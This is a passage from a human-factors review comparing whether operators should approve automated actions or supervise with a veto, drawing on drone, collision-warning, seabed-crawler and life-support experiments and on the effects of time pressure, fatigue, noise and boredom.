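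Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers improved trust. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ reliably, so this conclusion rests mostly on eye tracking. During voluntary handovers, aviators spent less time looking at tasks the automation was doing, which the researchers took as a sign of well-judged trust. But the automation performed only about 80 per cent as well as a perfect system would have, so looking at it less could equally indicate complacency. To tell which it was, the researchers would have needed to know whether the aviators missed errors they should have caught.

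Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that 24 people is a small sample, that ten-minute sessions are too short to show how trust develops, and that a desktop program lacks the complexity and danger of flight. They also tested only one version of each display. Their transparent panel covered the aviator's workload and the rules for dividing tasks, but not why the automation had chosen a certain radio frequency or fuel pump, so even a clear result would not apply to every kind of transparency.

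### What could reconcile the results

These studies may differ partly because of how much else people had to do. The students who chose between two vehicles had up to half a minute for each mission and no other task. Wright's participants had several duties, but the simulation paused while they decided whether to accept a detour, so they could read RoboLeader's reasons without missing anything. The Army aviators' tasks kept running while they looked at the panel. A warning light went out after five seconds, so a two-second glance at the panel while it was lit could use up much of the time they had to respond. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies in which transparency did not offset the harm from a competing task or time pressure.

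Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that results also varied with how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. The Army's panel was a separate window beside the four tasks, so an aviator had to look away from her work to read it. On the cargo ship in the previous section, the dashed line and the shaded wedge are on the chart that the operator is already watching. It is reasonable to expect them to take less of her attention, but none of these experiments compared the same information on the main display and in a separate window.

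Too little practice probably explains some of the null results. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who saw the detailed display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who began with the simple one. In the last 50 missions, students with the detailed display were faster and more sensitive than those with the simple one. These comparisons involve only about 30 people per group, but they suggest that a short trial can miss the benefits of a display that people need an hour or two to learn. The Army aviators had one short practice run with each combination before the test.

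People also check a system's reasons more when they expect errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the software would be. The detailed display helped them reject bad advice when they expected lower reliability but not when they expected high reliability, presumably because they then saw less reason to study it. Because of this complacency, transparency may help least with the most reliable systems.

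The explanation that fits the most cases is that information helps supervisors catch errors when they can check it against something else they know. RoboLeader's reason for a detour was useful because participants could check it against the commander's messages. The age of the report was not, because they had nothing to compare it with. This also explains why reasons added nothing once the map showed dangers on both routes, because people could then check the recommendation itself. It doesn't explain why the students caught no more errors, even though they could have compared the software's graphs with the map. But they had to look for a missing symbol among several graphs, while Wright's participants only had to compare one reason with one message.

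If this is right, a designer would do better to list the ways the system could be wrong than to ask how much transparency a display should have. For each one, the designer would ask what the operator would see on the screen and what she could compare it with. The display could make the comparison easier by marking any condition that appears on the map but not in the software's calculation. That would draw her attention to the possible error whether or not she was willing to study three graphs.

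### From judging advice to watching a system act

Most of these experiments tested people in the loop, who approve or reject advice. There is much less evidence that transparency helps a supervisor on the loop, whose job is different. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir sorted the experiments they reviewed into three types: responding to proposals, supervising agents, and only monitoring. Their favourable conclusion covers the first two but not monitoring.

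There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to supervisors who get no alerts. RoboLeader alerted participants whenever they had a decision to make, so Wright's study, like most of the takeover experiments with drivers, did not measure how long people take to notice a problem by themselves. Supervisors who are looking elsewhere will not benefit from a clear explanation on a screen.

The participants also met errors far more often than a real supervisor would. The software was wrong in 20 per cent of cases in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, 25 per cent in the experiment with confidence labels, 33 per cent in Wright's and 38 per cent in Mercado's. Operators would not put a ship or an aircraft into service with a system this unreliable. If detailed displays stop helping people to catch errors once those people expect the software to be reliable, the benefit could be very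 small for a system that fails once in a thousand trips.

Yet transparency might also help people who only watch a system, in ways these experiments couldn't detect. They get no approval requests to remind them what the system is doing, so a display of its current step and next move could help them more than it helps an approver. The 34 navigators in van de Merwe's experiment come closest to this case, because the ships in his research are meant to avoid collisions without waiting for approval. Transparency did affect the navigators' situation awareness.

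How information reaches a watcher may also matter. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people monitored self-driving ground vehicles and drones for hazards, using interfaces with visual cues, haptic cues (felt through the skin), or both. They reported better situation awareness, and no higher workload, with haptic or combined cues than with visual cues alone. This is plausible because a person can feel a vibration while looking at another screen.

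However, the participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed when they are not. The experiment also varied how the interface signalled a hazard rather than how much it revealed about the vehicle's reasoning. To test whether transparency helps a supervisor on the loop, researchers would have to run a system for an hour or more without requiring her input, make it fail once or twice with no alarm, and measure whether she stopped it in time.

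## Experiments that compare the two arrangements

Whatever an interface shows, its designers must still decide whether the system should wait for approval or act unless somebody stops it. Researchers can test which works better by having people do the same task both ways. Few have done so, and most of those who did also changed something else, such as the display or how much of the work the machine did.

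Even a perfectly controlled comparison would depend on how often the machine was wrong. Suppose an operator responds too late to some of the machine's proposals, and does so equally often under both arrangements. Consent then blocks some right actions, and exception lets some wrong ones through. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the cost of missing a right action, and *h* the cost of taking a wrong one. If she judges all the other proposals equally well under both arrangements, exception does less harm when

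*(1 − e) × c > e × h*

If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, exception is better than consent unless a wrong action is penalised more than 19 times as heavily as a missed right one. If the machine is wrong 25 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to three times. If it is never wrong, exception is never worse than consent. Experimenters can therefore determine much of the result in advance by choosing the error rate and the scoring.

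### Consent against exception with simulated drones

The clearest result in favour of consent comes from a 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise. Operators supervised one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. They performed best and had the best situation awareness under consent, although they did not always rate their workload lower. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones rose. Mitchell and colleagues do not say how large the advantage of consent was.

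In 2004, Ruff and another team compared consent and exception again, with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload, possibly because people did not use exception as the designers intended. When the software announced an action, they usually took it themselves before the time ran out. This was in effect giving consent, so the two conditions were nearly the same in practice. In a follow-up with four drones, the researchers varied the time allowed for a veto. Performance still did not differ between the arrangements, but shorter time limits raised workload and made performance worse.

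Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, describes the 2004 work differently, as showing that exception led to higher workload and poorer performance than consent. Both accounts could be right if Reynolds is referring to the short time limits, in which case the finding would be evidence only against hurried vetoes.

Reynolds also ran his own comparison with 24 students: eight trainee pilots, eight trainee air traffic controllers and eight students of human factors. A single simulated drone flew itself along a fixed route with 15 places to capture images. He expected people to be more accurate and more aware of the situation under consent, but to be faster and have a lower workload under exception. He found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness.

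This is one of the best-controlled comparisons, because both arrangements used the same simulator and the same kind of mission. But a study of 24 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so it does not show that the arrangements are equally good. The default also matters only when the operator fails to respond in time, and because each student had only one drone, that probably happened less often than it would have with four drones.

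### A 30-second veto over four drones

Mitchell and colleagues tested a busier job, in which each participant guided four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within half an hour. Most of the twelve participants were officers or reserve officer cadets. Each completed one session with 7 changes of plan, such as a new target, a new threat on the route or a cancelled strike, and another session with 13. The researchers built four versions of the software and assigned three people to each.

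| Level of automation | What the software provided | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| 2 | The same information on a coloured timeline | The operator |
| 4 | The timeline, with forecasts of overload and suggested remedies | The operator |
| 6 | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | The software, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

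The experiment left out level 5, management by consent, because the researchers thought it too similar to levels 4 and 6. It still compares the two arrangements, but only for firing. At levels 1, 2 and 4, a drone fired only if the operator told it to, so she was in the loop. At level 6 she was on the loop for firing, though she still had to change the routes herself.

The drones spent the least time waiting for attention under the veto version. Mitchell and colleagues call its advantage over every other version significant, but only the difference from the table version met their own threshold of *p* = .05. (The other two *p*-values were .053 and .078.) The way they counted waiting also helps explain the result, because a drone that was over its target and ready to fire counted as waiting until the operator clicked. Software that fires by itself removes this waiting even if operators supervise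 no better.

Their finding that veto operators had the best situation awareness has a similar weakness. The awareness ratings partly depended on how many targets an operator missed and how long her drones sat idle over them, and automatic firing improves both figures regardless of what the operator knows. The researchers also tested awareness directly by sending each operator 12 questions during the mission, but the answers did not match the ratings, and the researchers dropped the answers.

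The version that predicted overload did worst in the busy session. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested that the operator request permission to postpone a target's deadline. Operators began trying to perfect the whole schedule. They kept requesting a delay until the last possible moment, overlooked its effect on later targets, and meanwhile neglected their other drones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that designers should sometimes give operators fewer choices.

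That failure provides little evidence about whether a person should be in or on the loop, because the veto version had no forecasts. The fairest comparison is between the veto version and the plain timeline, which differed only in who fired and in the countdown. Their performance scores in the busy session did not differ significantly.

The most serious mistake an operator could make was to let a drone strike a target after headquarters had cancelled it. A red message and a sound announced each cancellation. Operators made this mistake once in the calmer sessions and seven times in the busy ones (*p* = .034). Each operator had about three opportunities to make it in a busy session, so the error rate there was roughly one in five. The difference between versions was far from significant (*p* = .878), and the people who used the table and fired every weapon themselves made the most mistakes,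 although the report's summary stresses such strikes as a drawback of the veto version. Eight mistakes among four groups of three people are too few to show which version is safest, but they do show that a busy enough operator can strike a cancelled target even when she fires the weapon herself.

The people with a veto correctly stopped an action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the situation and were not just clicking on a box when it appeared. Counting only uses of the veto box would also understate how often people intervened.

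Watching the mission did not free these operators for other work. They took about as long to answer messages as the people with the table, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think the operators had to work harder to keep track of a mission they were no longer carrying out.

Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the calmer sessions and 72 per cent in the busy ones. Queuing while the operator dealt with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that the number of vehicles one person can supervise will always be limited, however autonomous the vehicles become. Better automation can shorten queues and interactions, they reason, but it cannot ensure that a person notices every problem.

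The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers classified waiting as lost awareness unless the operator was dealing with the drone or about to turn to it after finishing with another. Overloaded operators sometimes gave up on a drone to manage the rest. One left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. Some of the waiting classified as lost awareness may therefore have been a choice. The share attributed to lost awareness would also fall if the drones could detect more of their own problems and sound an alert.

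### The disaster game

Fischer and colleagues report the largest apparent advantage for a human in the loop. In their disaster game, a planning program sends pairs of players to rescue targets from a radioactive cloud. They ran the game twice under each arrangement.

| | Headquarters on the loop | Headquarters in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Orders proposed | 51 | 50 |
| Orders sent to players | 51 | 39 |
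| Orders accepted | 24 (47% of those sent) | 30 (77%) |
| Orders completed | 21 (41% of those sent) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The completion rate rose by about 30 percentage points, but the share of targets rescued hardly changed. One reason is that headquarters screened the orders first, so those it rejected could not count as failures. Of the program's 45 proposals, it sent 34 unchanged and replaced or dropped 11, then added five of its own. If we count every proposed order, the completion rate in the loop is 28 out of 50, or 56 per cent. That is still higher than 41 per cent, but the improvement is about half as large.

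The researchers also redesigned the software between the trials, which is another reason to doubt the comparison. In the earlier trial, with headquarters on the loop, its staff nominally had a veto, but they could intervene only by typing messages into a channel that everyone shared, and players carried out just 5 of their 16 instructions. In the later trial, headquarters could cancel an order or drag players and targets into new pairs on a screen. The players' phones now showed each order on a map as well as in words, which seems to have reduced confusion about where to go and with whom.

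The program also replanned at different times in the two trials. In the first, it replanned whenever a pair finished a rescue or a player rejected an order, and it often split up pairs who were working well. Players followed 91 per cent of orders that let them keep their partner after a rescue, 50 per cent of those that gave them a new one, and 22 per cent of those that interrupted a rescue in progress. In the second trial, headquarters decided when to replan and could tell the program to leave a pair alone. A simple rule in the program could have prevented many of the interruptions without anyone's approval.

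Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the interface and differences between the groups may have affected the results, and they present the numbers mainly to supplement their observations of how people played. Their significance tests treat every order as independent, but orders in the same game share the same players, headquarters and cloud, so the study effectively compares two games with two others.

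The observations show more about what approval can do. In one case, two players were already on their way to a target but had not both pressed "accept", so the program proposed a new task for them. The person at headquarters saw on the map where they were going, worked out what had happened and told the program not to reassign them. He had information that the program lacked and could act on it quickly.

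In another game, the person at headquarters called the program's first plan stupid and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud, because he wanted to rescue the distant ones first. Two of these orders had to end early, two players died in the game, and the team rescued only one of the three targets. The program had a model of how the cloud would move, but it did not warn him about the likely result of his changes. Headquarters sometimes approved plans quickly and without discussion, which needlessly split up pairs. Headquarters corrected some of the program's mistakes when approving plans, but it missed others and introduced a few of its own.

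### A thoughtful approver and an obedient one

An experiment by Cummings and colleagues shows what a person can add to an automated planner. It used the unmanned vehicles that divide their tasks by auction, but no new plan took effect until an operator approved it. The planner offered a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and the operator could accept it, change it or keep the old one. She could also send vehicles to search an area she chose.

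To represent the planner working alone, the researchers compared these operators with one person who approved every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search. Both conditions therefore had a human in the loop, but only the operators' approvals involved a decision.

People who thought about the plans changed about 30 per cent of them, found up to 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator, and searched up to 30 per cent more of the area. The planner could calculate search paths only four waypoints ahead, so it tended to miss distant unsearched places. A person could see such a gap on the map and send a vehicle there.

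The size of the benefit depended on how often new plans came. When they came every two minutes, the obedient operator's vehicles searched about as much of the area as everyone else's, probably because the vehicles had more time to search between plans. The thoughtful operators still found over 20 per cent more targets, which suggests that they chose better places to look.

They did not measurably improve the tracking of targets that the vehicles had already found. Tracking requires fast calculations about where several moving targets will be, and the planner managed it without help 79 to 99 per cent of the time. They also did not increase the number of hostile targets destroyed. Once an operator had identified a target as hostile, an armed aircraft followed it until the order to fire arrived, so she had little left to improve.

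The main weakness is that the comparison includes only nine of the 31 participants. These nine followed the instructions to review new plans when the software prompted them, and they performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts some or most of the time. The result therefore shows what good operators can add, and it may not hold for average ones. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation made the whole system perform worse.

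The nine operators also worked under favourable conditions. Each session lasted ten minutes, and they were busy for only 44 per cent of the time on average, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to drop. With more vehicles, they might have had less time to think about each plan and behaved more like the obedient operator.

### Collision warnings

Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, studied a task in which a slow response is dangerous. Six pilots each flew a simulated drone through the busy airspace around Los Angeles, and a collision-avoidance system sometimes told them to climb or descend. On some flights they had to edit the route by hand, and on others they could enter the new altitude through a quicker control. Under exception, the software showed the proposed change in a box. Pilots could accept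 or reject it, and if they did neither within five seconds, the software made the change.

| | Manual editing | Quick altitude control | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 10.8 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Warnings obeyed | 74% | 64% | 90% |

Pilots of crewed aircraft have five seconds to respond to such a warning, and a satellite link can add as much as two seconds for a drone. Neither manual method was fast enough on average. For this task, a system that had to wait for a pilot to edit the route would often have acted too late.

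However, the experiment could hardly have come out against exception, because Kenny and Fern counted every warning as correct and the software always followed it. This made *e* zero in the inequality above. When a drone did not follow a warning under exception, the pilot had presumably intervened. Including some faulty warnings would test a veto more fairly, especially since the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often let faulty actions through.

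We also cannot tell how much of the speed came from the default and how much from the box, because clicking "accept" is quicker than editing a route, whatever happens when the time runs out. Kenny and Fern could have separated the two effects by adding flights with the same box and five-second limit, but with the change cancelled if the pilot did nothing. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which is called management by consent.

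They conclude that a pilot should remain on the loop, partly because workload was lower under exception than under full automation. Their averages don't support that claim about workload. Pilots rated time pressure at 4.4 out of 10 under exception and 3.9 under full automation, and physical demand at 2.2 and 2.3. A better reason to keep a pilot on the loop is that real warnings may be wrong, but the experiment did not test whether the pilots would notice a wrong warning.

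### Steering and handling machines from a distance

In *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wang (2014) deliberately gave the automation problems it could not handle. Twelve students steered a simulated 16-ton crawler along a path on the seabed. They knew that the automation could follow the path but could not avoid obstacles or recover when the tracks lost their grip.

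Each student steered in three ways. Under manual control, they moved two joysticks, one for each track. Under haptic shared control, the joysticks also pushed their hands towards the correct course. Under supervisory control, the crawler drove itself until the student pulled a joystick back. Students were therefore in the loop under manual control and on the loop under supervisory control. Shared control fits neither description neatly, because the person and the machine move the same joysticks at the same time.

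The crawler followed the path best under supervisory control. Between obstacles, it was typically 22 centimetres off course, compared with 35 under shared control and 45 under manual control. But students took longer to react to an obstacle when supervising, at 1.55 seconds instead of 1.27. When the tracks unexpectedly slipped, the crawler also strayed further from the path under supervisory control than under manual control. The meta-analysis of automation levels also found better routine performance and a worse response to failure.

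The slower reaction made little difference here. The crawler's top speed was one metre per second, so it moved at most 28 centimetres in the extra 0.28 seconds. The share of obstacles it hit did not differ significantly between manual control (15 per cent) and supervisory control (19 per cent). A car at 30 metres per second would travel more than eight metres in the same time, so the same delay could matter much more on a road.

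Shared control had the highest collision rate, at 26 per cent, but the simulator's design may partly explain this. Each obstacle appeared when the crawler was seven seconds away from it at its current speed. Students drove more slowly under shared control, so obstacles appeared closer to the crawler and left less room to steer around them.

The result for the slip is weaker than the one for routine steering because it comes from four students in each condition. Wang counted only the first slip each student experienced, since students might have expected another after that.

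*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes two similar studies of a remote robot that handles objects. In shared control, a person made the large movements and the robot made the precise ones. In supervisory control, the robot made all the movements and the person had to detect and correct its errors. When the robot was reliable, people performed better with supervisory control, found it less work and preferred it, but they were less engaged. When it was unreliable, performance and workload depended on how often it made errors and what kind. A designer therefore cannot choose between the arrangements by testing them only with a robot that never fails.

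The table lists the main comparisons. Several are between supervision and manual or shared control, where the person does part of the work herself instead of approving what a machine proposes.

| Study | Task and participants | What did better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues (2002) | One, two or four simulated drones | Consent | The 2004 experiments did not find the same advantage |
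| Ruff and colleagues (2004) | Two or four simulated drones | Neither | People usually acted before the software did |
| Reynolds | One simulated drone; 24 students | Neither | Too small to rule out a moderate difference |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Four simulated drones; 12 people | Exception, for waiting time; neither, for wrongful strikes | Three people per version, and no consent version |
| Fischer and colleagues | Disaster game; two games per arrangement | In the loop, for completed orders; neither, for rescues | The interface and the timing of new plans also changed |
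| Cummings and colleagues | Search, tracking and attack; 9 of 31 people | Thoughtful approval, for searching; neither, for tracking and attack | Only the best performers counted, and both conditions required approval |
| Kenny and Fern | Collision warnings; 6 pilots | Exception | The software was never wrong |
| Wang | Seabed crawler; 12 students | Supervisory control, for routine steering; manual control, after a slip | Only four students per condition for the slip |
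| *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* | Remote robot; two user studies | Supervisory control, when the robot was reliable | The alternative was shared control, not approval |

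## Effects of time pressure, fatigue and boredom

None of those comparisons set out to test people who were exhausted, frightened or bored by a long shift, although real supervisors can be any of these. Researchers call the causes of these states stressors, but they use "stress" for several things: a demand that exceeds the time or attention a person has, a threat of harm, fatigue, or unpleasant surroundings such as a noisy room. These can have opposite effects. A deadline makes people answer faster, while a night without sleep slows them down.

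According to the psychologist Robert Hockey's model of compensatory control, someone under strain works harder at the task she considers most important and puts less effort into the others. An experiment that measures only the main task may therefore show no harm. An approver will probably keep up her main task, which is answering requests. A supervisor on the loop often has other work, and may monitor the system less closely if nothing has gone wrong for hours.

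### Time pressure

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) defines time pressure as the urgency to decide within a limited period. People under time pressure attend mainly to the most striking cues and rely more on rules of thumb, which can work well for experts. The resulting stress can make them consider fewer alternatives and stick to their first choice. People can also feel this stress before the deadline because they anticipate it. A countdown to the end of the intervention window could therefore add some stress.

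One explanation for the errors is that people gather evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough, and that a deadline makes them settle for less. Suppose an operator picks up one clue per second about whether a proposal is good, and each clue is right 60 per cent of the time. She decides as soon as one answer leads by *k* clues. Then

*chance of a correct decision = 1.5ᵏ ÷ (1 + 1.5ᵏ)*

where 1.5 is 60 divided by 40. If she waits for a lead of five clues, she is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 19 seconds on average. If she settles for a lead of three, she takes only 8 seconds but is right 77 per cent of the time.

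In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task from the transparency experiments. The shorter limit made people less accurate and raised their workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, and people trusted the software more and found it easier to use, but the display did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

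That does not mean transparency is useless in a hurry. Suppose a detailed display raised accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent with 25 seconds, and from 72 to 77 per cent with 12. It would be worth having at either speed, but the shorter limit would still cost eight percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

The participants in this experiment were approvers, and they knew a decision was due. A supervisor with a 12-second intervention window has less time than they did, because she must first notice that something is wrong. Time pressure affects approvers too. Airline pilots who had to consent to their automation's actions also missed more conflicts when they were short of time.

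Pressure can also make a supervisor act when she should wait. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment with remote operators of an automated vehicle, who normally saw a visual alert ten seconds after the vehicle stopped. When the researchers removed the alert, operators became more likely to intervene, though the researchers had expected them to miss occasions when they had to step in. The researchers attribute this to a psychological pressure to act, and argue that feedback about the vehicle's state reassures people that doing nothing can be the right response.

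### A pace set by the machine

When a planner keeps offering new plans for approval, it determines how fast the operator must work. If an operator takes 15 seconds to review a plan, reviewing one every two minutes takes an eighth of her time, and reviewing one every 30 seconds takes half.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted operators at three different rates to consider new plans for a team of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could overload the operators and make the whole team perform worse. Some operators ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule, which raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People who played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner and got better results.

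The obvious remedy is to let operators set the pace. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to set the time between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
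|---|---|---|---|
| People who never changed it | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average interval for the median operator | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Targets found, and time spent tracking them | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Fewer | Most | Fewer |

Many people stayed near the starting value, so the designer's default largely determined the pace even though anyone could change it. The dial did help with workload. In the earlier experiment, operators were busier when fixed prompts came at short intervals, but operators using the dial were about equally busy in all three sessions.

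Performance was still worst in the sessions that began with a prompt every 30 seconds. The starting interval made no reliable difference to how often people opened the planner to look at a new plan, so more frequent replanning can't easily explain the worse results. The prompts themselves may have hurt performance, since each one turned a button green and played a sound while the operator was trying to identify targets. The three sessions also used different scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty.

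An operator in these experiments could ignore a prompt at little risk, because the vehicles carried on with the last plan she had approved. Under management by exception, a planner that produced a new plan every few seconds could replace a plan several times while she was still reading it. But requiring approval does not prevent every mistake by a busy operator. Mitchell and colleagues found that people who fired each weapon themselves still struck cancelled targets.

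### A simulated emergency

According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Missy Cummings told a workshop about a small experiment in which supervisory control helped drone operators in normal conditions. Supervisory control could slow things down in a simulated accident, but it was no worse than manual control.

She was probably referring to an experiment by her own group at Duke University. The university's *Experimental Overview* sets out a plan for 36 participants to fly a drone through a nuclear plant damaged by an earthquake. They had to reach a control panel, read the state of the reactor and bring the drone back. After they read the panel, they heard an explosion, and the building changed so that the drone could not leave the way it had come in.

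One group learned to fly the drone with two on-screen joysticks and used them in the test. Another learned to set waypoints on a map, which the drone followed on its own. A third group learned both methods but used waypoints in the test. The researchers expected the manual training to help this group after the explosion, when the drone might need finer control.

Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reports that people trained only on waypoints outperformed the joystick group, while people trained on both did poorly. Kim suggests that extra training can degrade skills a person already has. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, also found that people trained on both methods were worse at choosing the right action at the right time. In their study, the waypoint interface tended to do better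 than manual control, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If this is the experiment Cummings meant, it gives little reason to blame supervisory control for the slowdown. Everyone had to find a new way out after the explosion, which takes time with any interface. The experiment also compared two ways of flying a drone, and nobody approved or vetoed the drone's decisions. If the drone had planned its own way out, an approver could have rejected a route through a blocked corridor before the drone set off, while a supervisor would have had to notice the problem during the flight.

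### A night without sleep

A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology found that tired people relied on a machine less and checked it more, contrary to what might be expected. The group had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide. When a fault occurred, an alarm sounded, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair.

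Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault. The other half had one that also carried out every step of the remedy once they confirmed it, which is management by consent. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on each reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore count how many relevant readings each student looked at. They had told everyone that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

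Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it made one wrong diagnosis. Half the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

| | By day | After 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
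| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Relevant readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students took longer, checked more and were much better at catching the aid's error. The seven who followed the error by day had checked less and less as the session went on, and looked at only 62 per cent of the readings relevant to that fault. The nine who caught the error looked at all of them. The comparison rests on only eight mistakes, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

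Because they took this care, the students reported more effort at night and became slower at a second task, clicking an icon to confirm the radio link. Hockey's model predicts both effects. Students with the more automated aid diagnosed faults as fast at night as by day, but when the researchers took the aid away, they struggled more at night. Students with the simpler aid showed no such night-time difficulty.

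The result is encouraging for approvers, but it has limits. Students faced a fault every six or seven minutes, and an alarm announced each one, so they never had to notice a problem by themselves. A tired supervisor on the loop may have neither frequent faults nor alarms to announce them. Supervisors may also fall asleep, and then they cannot compensate by taking extra care. NASA researchers studying partly automated driving found signs that the passive role itself makes drivers sleepier, especially if they are already short of sleep.

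People also seem unable to compensate fully for fatigue when the work is hard. Piechowski (2024) had 62 people dock a simulated spacecraft by hand, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. Docking became less accurate after the sleepless night, but only at the difficult levels. An operator who has to take over from a failed machine is likely to face a difficult task.

### Noise

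One study used the Berlin group's simulation to examine the effects of noise. Sixty people trained for four hours and then worked for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. They could choose how much of the work to automate, and the researchers varied whether they chose freely, received prompts or had to make a choice. All three methods reduced the harm noise did to performance, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy.

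Choosing more automation in noise is a reasonable way to cope, and it worked in this experiment. But it can move an operator from approving actions to watching them, just when she has less attention to spare. If the automation then fails, she may have the same trouble as the sleep-deprived Berlin students who lost the more automated aid. The noise experiment shows that people choose more automation when they can, so a designer who offers the choice should test what happens when the automation fails in a noisy room.

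In a second experiment with 36 people, the team compared operators who chose the level of automation themselves with operators whose system changed it according to how well they were performing. Neither method clearly led to better performance in noise. Operators who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while the others reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. A system meant to relieve stress can therefore add to it, perhaps because people dislike having a machine judge their work.

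### Boredom and vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to stay ready for rare signals over a long period. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed enemy submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

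Supervising drones can give a person even less to do than Mackworth's task. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* describes four-hour simulated missions that required the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Operators became less able to keep their attention on the mission as the hours passed, and they were distracted almost half the time. But they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system, so a test that measured only those reactions could have missed the problem.

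Research on the same kind of mission found that operators with low vigilance did worse overall, but that distraction did no great harm to people who managed it well. The length of each lapse probably matters more than the total time distracted. In the earlier example, an operator needs 14 seconds to stop a drone and has a 30-second window. If she looks away for 10 seconds in every 20, she always has time, because she never starts more than 10 seconds late. If she reads a magazine for 10 minutes in every 20, she is distracted for the same share of the shift but will be too late for nearly half of the failures.

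Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two explanations for why vigilance declines. Peter Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tests, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control, faults that real workplaces need not have. Joel Warm and his colleagues think better displays won't solve the problem, because automation still turns an active operator into a monitor. Wohleber cites a drone study by Warm's group that found that vigilance declined.

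In 2008, Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that the vigilance monitoring requires is hard mental work and stressful in itself. People rate the workload of such tasks as high and feel more stressed at the end than at the start. On this view, attention declines with use, as it does in other demanding work.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If operators are bored, giving them something useful to do should help. If watching has worn them out, extra work could make matters worse, and they need shorter watches and breaks. Each explanation could be true of different people. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant supervise unmanned vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts designed to recapture attention and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people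 who were distracted for much of the session, but possibly unsuitable for people who could concentrate for long periods.

Boredom is mainly a danger for supervisors on the loop, because requests for approval break up the time for those in the loop. Supervisors may seek such interruptions. In Clare's experiment, most people changed the setting when prompts came only every two minutes, usually to get them sooner, and the researchers suggest boredom as a possible reason. But adding requests just to keep a supervisor awake would risk approval fatigue.

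### The inverted U

The inverted-U account is meant to explain all these effects with one curve. According to this account, people perform best at an intermediate level of arousal (general alertness and activation) and badly when arousal is too low or too high. Bored and sleepy operators are on the left of the curve, and hurried or frightened ones are on the right. The peak is supposed to come at a lower level of arousal for difficult tasks than for easy ones.

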